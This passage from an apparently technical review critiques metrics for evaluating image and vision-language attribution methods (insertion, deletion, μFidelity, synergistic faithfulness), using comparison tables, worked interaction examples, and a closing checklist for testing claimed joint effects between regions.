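μFidelity = correlation between Σ_{i in S} a(i) and v(N) − v(N without S), over random groups S

Here a(i) is the score that the explanation gives to region i. The best possible value is 1. On an ordinary ResNet-101, the three measures pick three different winners:

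| Method | Insertion | Deletion | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.2613 | 0.1148 | 0.4556 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.1482 | **0.0521** | 0.1822 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.2878 | 0.1944 | 0.1399 |
| RISE | 0.4920 | 0.1101 | 0.3827 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.4448 | 0.0866 | **0.5805** |
| LiMA | **0.6538** | 0.0567 | 0.4203 |

Integrated gradients has the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. Its maps tend to mark scattered pixels, so the deletion test covers the photograph in black specks. These specks may make the network fail regardless of which pixels they cover. The insertion test reveals the same scattered pixels on a black background, which shows the network almost nothing it can recognise. Blacking out an equal number of randomly scattered pixels would show how much of the deletion score comes from the specks.

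HSIC-Attribution, which measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the model's output, leads clearly on μFidelity, while LiMA scores below even plain gradients. Gu and colleagues found the same reversal on CLIP ViT-L/14, where greedy search was far ahead of plain gradients on insertion (0.8239 against 0.4404) but behind on μFidelity (0.1743 against 0.1881).

For misclassified images, Chen and colleagues use the average highest confidence. It is the highest probability that the correct class reaches at any point on the insertion curve, usually with a limit on how much of the image is visible, averaged over images:

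highest confidence = max v(S_t), over all t for which S_t covers at most a given share of the image

This measure can also reverse the ranking given by the insertion score. On misclassified photographs with CLIP ViT-L, LiMA reaches a higher peak with SAM's segments than with SLICO's (0.7878 against 0.7583 with no limit), but its insertion score is lower (0.4151 against 0.4789). One large, well-placed segment can produce a high peak, and the measure does not include what happens after it.

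Without a limit on how much of the input is shown, confidence may peak only once most of it is visible. When ImageBind misclassified sounds, the highest confidence under integrated gradients was only 0.0776 with up to three-quarters of the spectrogram visible, but 0.3904 with no limit. A group that covers more than three-quarters of the input is not a compact explanation. The measure is nearly useless on correctly classified images because every curve ends with the full image, which scores high. On CLIP ViT-L/14, Gu and colleagues report highest confidences of 0.9081 for plain gradients and 0.9707 for greedy search.

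Dividing an image into more regions also gives more places to stop, which can raise the highest confidence but not lower it. When Chen and colleagues went from 49 regions to 121 on ImageBind, the highest confidence with a quarter of the image visible rose from 0.5351 to 0.6167. The extra stopping places aren't the whole explanation, because the insertion score, which is an average, rose too.

### Why μFidelity can't credit a pair

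μFidelity adds up the scores of the hidden regions, so it assumes that the loss from hiding a group is roughly the sum of the losses from its members. The stop sign shows how badly the assumption can fail.

When the test hides one region at a time, the loss is 0.55 for either half of the sign and 0.10 for the pole. Shapley values rank the regions in the same order and have a correlation of 1 with these losses. When the test hides two regions at a time, the loss is 0.60 for the two halves together and 0.85 for one half and the pole. A map can match these losses only if it scores the pole higher than either half of the sign. Such a map gets a correlation of 1, while the Shapley values get −1 (author's arithmetic).

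The problem is worse with the two divided signs. With the model "A and B, or C and D", hiding AB or CD doesn't change the output, because the other sign is intact, while hiding any of the other four pairs lowers it by 1. The correlation between the pair sums and the drops in output is exactly 0 for any four numbers a map assigns, or undefined if all the sums are equal (author's derivation). Even the best possible map with one number per region would therefore score no better than noise.

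So a low μFidelity is weak evidence against a method that looks for groups. But it doesn't follow that LiMA scores low because it captures synergy. The low μFidelity could also come from the formula that converts LiMA's ranking into scores, which has faults described in the section on greedy search. Kernel SHAP is additive by design, as the test assumes, and still has the lowest μFidelity in the table, so matching that assumption is not enough to do well. Testing whether interactions are responsible would require measuring them on each image and checking whether LiMA falls further behind where they are strong. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues report such a comparison.

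### The same method in two papers

RISE's insertion score on CLIP ViT-L is about 0.10 higher in Gu and colleagues' tests than in Chen and colleagues', and several other methods differ by more. Each cell gives insertion, deletion and μFidelity:

| Method | Chen and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.1938 / 0.3040 / 0.1010 | 0.4404 / 0.4783 / 0.1881 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3560 / 0.1600 / 0.0881 | 0.4213 / 0.5012 / 0.1887 |
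| Grad-ECLIP | 0.4783 / 0.1374 / 0.3205 | 0.6488 / 0.2791 / 0.1595 |
| RISE | 0.5345 / 0.1615 / 0.3244 | 0.6364 / 0.3161 / 0.1509 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.4397 / 0.1565 / 0.3232 | 0.6755 / 0.2617 / 0.1600 |

The ranking of the methods differs between the two columns, as do their scores. RISE beats HSIC-Attribution on insertion in the first column and loses to it in the second. On μFidelity, the two gradient methods are far behind the other three in the first column and ahead of them in the second. If someone combined the two papers' scores into one ranking of these five methods, the result would depend heavily on which scores they chose.

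Gu and colleagues average heat maps over superpixels, give RISE ten times as many masks as Chen and colleagues do, and choose their photographs differently. They shuffle the validation set and take the first 5,000 photographs that the model classifies correctly, so some classes appear more often than others. Chen and colleagues take five correctly classified photographs from each of the 1,000 classes.

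Averaging over superpixels probably matters most. On ResNet-101, the insertion score for integrated gradients rises from 0.1482 to 0.5062, while its deletion score worsens from 0.0521 to 0.3347. The number of masks can't explain these changes because integrated gradients uses no random masks. The changes would be expected if the original deletion score came from scattered specks. Hiding whole superpixels leaves larger intact areas, so the model keeps more of its response at each step of either curve. No experiment changes this setting alone, so the explanation is unconfirmed.

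Averaging makes comparisons with search methods fairer, because every method then ranks the same units. However, the test no longer evaluates the map that a user of Grad-ECLIP or integrated gradients would see. With or without averaging, an improvement in AUC is meaningful only within one table.

### Tests with a known answer

Planted evidence avoids the problem of not knowing what the model really uses. For example, in MoXI's digit task, visual SET-SUM, a repeated digit counts only once toward the sum. For an ideal network shown the digits 9, 9, 3 and 1, the interaction between the two nines is 9 − 9 − 9 + 0 = −9, and every other pair has an interaction of 0 (author's arithmetic). After selecting one nine, the search should therefore skip the other.

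SET-SUM contains no synergy, so it can't show that MoXI would find two regions that matter only in combination. A variant in which the correct answer is "yes" only when the grid contains both a 3 and a 7 would test this. Each digit would be worth 0 alone, and the pair would be worth 1, an interaction of +1. A greedy search on v would gain nothing by starting with either digit, and the experiment would show how often it still finds both.

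*H-Sets* uses DecoyMNIST, which Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez made in 2017 by adding a grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit image. In the training images, the shade of the square indicates the digit, so a network can learn to classify digits by the shade instead of their shape. In the test images, the shade is random. A good explanation of a network that relies on the shade should mark the square.

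This is a fair test of whether a method finds evidence outside the object. It is a weak test of interaction, because a method that scored pixels one at a time could pass. The square is enough by itself, and its pixels all have the same shade, so any few of them carry the same information as the rest.

Both tests also assume that the network learned the planted rule. The rule holds in the data by design, but the network may have learned only part of it or found another shortcut. Before grading explanations, the experimenter should change the planted evidence and confirm that the network's answers change with it.

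### Images and words together

A model that answers questions about images has two sources of evidence, the image and the question. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) argue in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* that insertion and deletion tests fail when they alter only one of these. In their example, the question is "Is there a tennis racket?" and the explanation is a box that a person drew around the racket. Deleting the contents of the box barely lowers the model's confidence, so the explanation gets a very poor deletion score.

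They then consider an extreme case in which the model can answer perfectly from either the image or the text. If the text is left intact, the model's confidence stays at 1 no matter how much of the image is removed. Every explanation, even a random one, therefore gets the worst possible deletion score and the best possible insertion score.

The criticism is partly right, because a test that leaves the text intact can't show that the image would have been enough on its own. But a flat deletion curve may also be a correct finding. If the model answers "yes" regardless of the picture, the box around the racket is not a faithful explanation, however sensible it looks. Two more runs would help separate these cases, one with the image blank and the question intact, and one with the image intact and the question masked.

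Ky and colleagues also ranked nine explanation methods, one of them random, once by altering the image and once by altering the text. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.06, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Nine methods form 36 pairs, so the rankings put 17 pairs in the same order and 19 in opposite orders (author's arithmetic). The correlation was 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar, a benchmark whose questions are meant to require the image.

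They call this an evaluation collapse. With so few methods, even the 0.50 isn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). There is also no strong reason to expect the two tests to agree, since a method can be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words. The result is a good reason not to use one test to judge both abilities, but it doesn't show that either test is wrong about the ability it measures.

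Their replacement is the interaction formula applied to two large groups. Let P be the top share k of image patches in an explanation, and W the top share k of words. N now contains all the patches and all the words. The metric averages two quantities:

v(P ∪ W) − v(P) − v(W) + v(∅)

v(N) − v(N without P) − v(N without W) + v(N without P and W)

The first is the interaction between P and W with everything else hidden, and the second is their interaction with everything else visible. Averaging over k from 0 to 1 gives the final score, called synergistic faithfulness. Computing it with ten values of k takes 62 model runs.

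Ky and colleagues tested this shortcut against the Shapley interaction index on 200 image–question pairs. To make the exact index computable, they treated P and W as two players and merged everything else into a few large blocks. The rank correlation was 0.92, and the shortcut reduced the average time from 281 seconds to 11. The two extreme contexts therefore approximate the full average over contexts well.

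The correlation doesn't show that the metric distinguishes good explanations from bad ones, because it was 0.90 even for random explanations. Some questions make a model combine image and text more than others do, and any two measures of interaction will both be higher for those questions.

The main results cover three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and three sets of questions:

| Method | CVBench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall |
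|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 |
| Attention rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 |
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 |

AttnLRP, which traces relevance backwards through a transformer's layers, ranks first. LLaVA-CAM and TAM, both designed for vision-language models, barely beat random explanations. In a statistical model that allows for differences between datasets, models and questions, AttnLRP scores 0.029 above random, while LLaVA-CAM and TAM score 0.008 above it. Ky and colleagues suspect that LLaVA-CAM and TAM work as object detectors, marking what a person would expect to see instead of what the model combines with the question.

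Those gaps are small compared with the random score of 0.073. Random explanations do so well because, when k reaches 1, P is the whole image and W is the whole question whatever the explanation, so every method gets the same value at that end of the curve (author's derivation). It is better to read the results after subtracting the random score for each question, as the statistical model in effect does on average.

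In the extreme case that motivated it, the metric also gives a perfect explanation a lower score than a useless one. Suppose again that the model can answer from either source, and that its confidence is 0 with both hidden. A perfect explanation picks out the decisive patches and the decisive words, so both of its quantities are 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. An explanation that picks useless patches and words gets 0 until it happens to include a decisive one (author's arithmetic). Ky and colleagues claim that a high score guarantees synergy, which is closer to the truth than the claim that a faithful explanation gets a high score. They reduce the problem by choosing datasets whose makers tried to prevent answers from text alone.

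This benchmark includes none of the search methods for image regions. Ky and colleagues left out EAGLE because it doesn't score the words of the question, and FIXLIP because of how much computation it needs on long inputs. The benchmark also measures only interactions between image and text, but the formula would work just as well within an image. P and W would then be two parts of a selected group, and the formula would directly test whether those parts depend on each other.

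### When the masked image is the problem

Nearly all these tests show the model images unlike those in its training data. This mismatch adds noise or lowers a score when a test measures a single region, but it can make a pair of regions appear synergistic when they are not.

Suppose regions A and B each add 0.40 independently, but the network responds only half as strongly when a single region is visible in a black image. Then v(A) and v(B) are both 0.20, while v(AB) is 0.80, so the interaction is 0.80 − 0.20 − 0.20 = +0.40. With the rest of the photograph visible, the same two regions have an interaction of 0 (author's arithmetic). An interaction that is large in a nearly empty image but vanishes in a nearly full one is therefore suspect, though a genuine interaction can also depend on context.

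A control can separate the two explanations by keeping the visible area constant. Take two regions of plain background, X and Y, that are about the same size as A and B, and compute

v(AB) − v(AX) − v(BX) + v(XY)

Each image now shows two regions. In the example this gives 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0 = 0, which is correct. The control works only if X and Y are irrelevant to the model, so it is best to repeat the control with several choices of background.

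In 2018, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the highest-ranked pixels from every training image and retraining the network, so that the gaps would no longer be unfamiliar. But the retrained network can learn to use whatever evidence is left. If the ranking removed one of two identical stop signs from every photograph, the retrained network would rely on the other. Retraining therefore shows whether a network can learn the task without the removed pixels, not whether the original network used them.

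### Stability, and what people do with groups

Different explanations can have the same AUC. For the stop sign, the orders A, B, C and B, A, C have the same curves. For the two divided signs, a search that finds AB gets the same score as one that finds CD. The benchmarks report averages over thousands of images and don't test whether a second run would select the same regions.

The most direct recent evidence is the small overlap between TRACE's groups of four and eight regions. But a change in the selection isn't always an error. If both groups restore the response when shown alone, the image has two explanations. If one fails when the hidden regions are filled differently, the search probably picked up noise. Reporting how often each region appears over, for example, ten runs would hide this difference, because it counts each region separately rather than as part of a group.

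People can't tell whether an attribution is faithful just by looking at it. In a photograph of a clownfish, HSIC-Attribution marks the fish more neatly than LiMA does, but LanguageBind's response doesn't rise as those regions are revealed. LiMA selects the fish and some of its surroundings, and the model recognises the fish when shown those regions. Chen and colleagues conclude that attribution should be judged by objective metrics rather than by people.

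Scores based on where the object is have the same weakness as human judgement. If the model uses the background together with the object, these scores penalise an explanation for correctly including the background. On rare object categories in LVIS, the detector method ODAM puts about 21% of its map's weight inside the object's box, compared with 14% for greedy search with 50 regions, but greedy search has the better insertion score, 0.3411 against 0.2009.

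Testing whether an explanation helps people is separate from testing whether it is faithful, and it requires human participants. There is little evidence that explanations based on groups of regions help. The ShapBPT survey measured only preference, and the Go players' reactions suggest that faithful groups can be hard to understand. The older study of Structured Attention Graphs is still the most informative, because its participants had to predict what the model would do.

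That kind of task suits joint effects well. An experimenter could show one set of participants a heat map and another set a list of region groups, then ask both what will happen to the model's answer if half of the sign disappears. Participants who understand that the model needs both halves should predict that the answer will change. If one of two complete signs disappears instead, they should predict that the answer will stay the same. Preference ratings don't measure whether participants understand this difference.

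### A checklist for a claimed joint effect

Someone who claims that a model uses regions A and B together should be able to show the following.

1. **The four group values.** Compute v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none), and publish all four numbers.
2. **The same calculation in several contexts.** Repeat it with everything else visible and with at least ten random selections of the other regions visible. Add the context to all four images, including the one called "none". With the pole visible, the sign's halves give 0.90 − 0.35 − 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.50. Twelve contexts take 48 runs.
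3. **Contexts that the search didn't use.** The strongest of 1,176 pairs will look more than three standard deviations above average by chance if the measurements are pure noise. New random contexts remove most of that advantage.
4. **A comparison with ordinary pairs.** Test other pairs of the same size and the same distance apart. Neighbouring regions often interact, so a positive number alone is not remarkable.
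5. **Another fill, another boundary and another scale.** Recompute the result with a second fill, with the line between A and B moved, and in log-odds.
6. **The leave-out effect of the pair.** Hide A and B together in the full image. If the response survives, the model doesn't depend on the pair.
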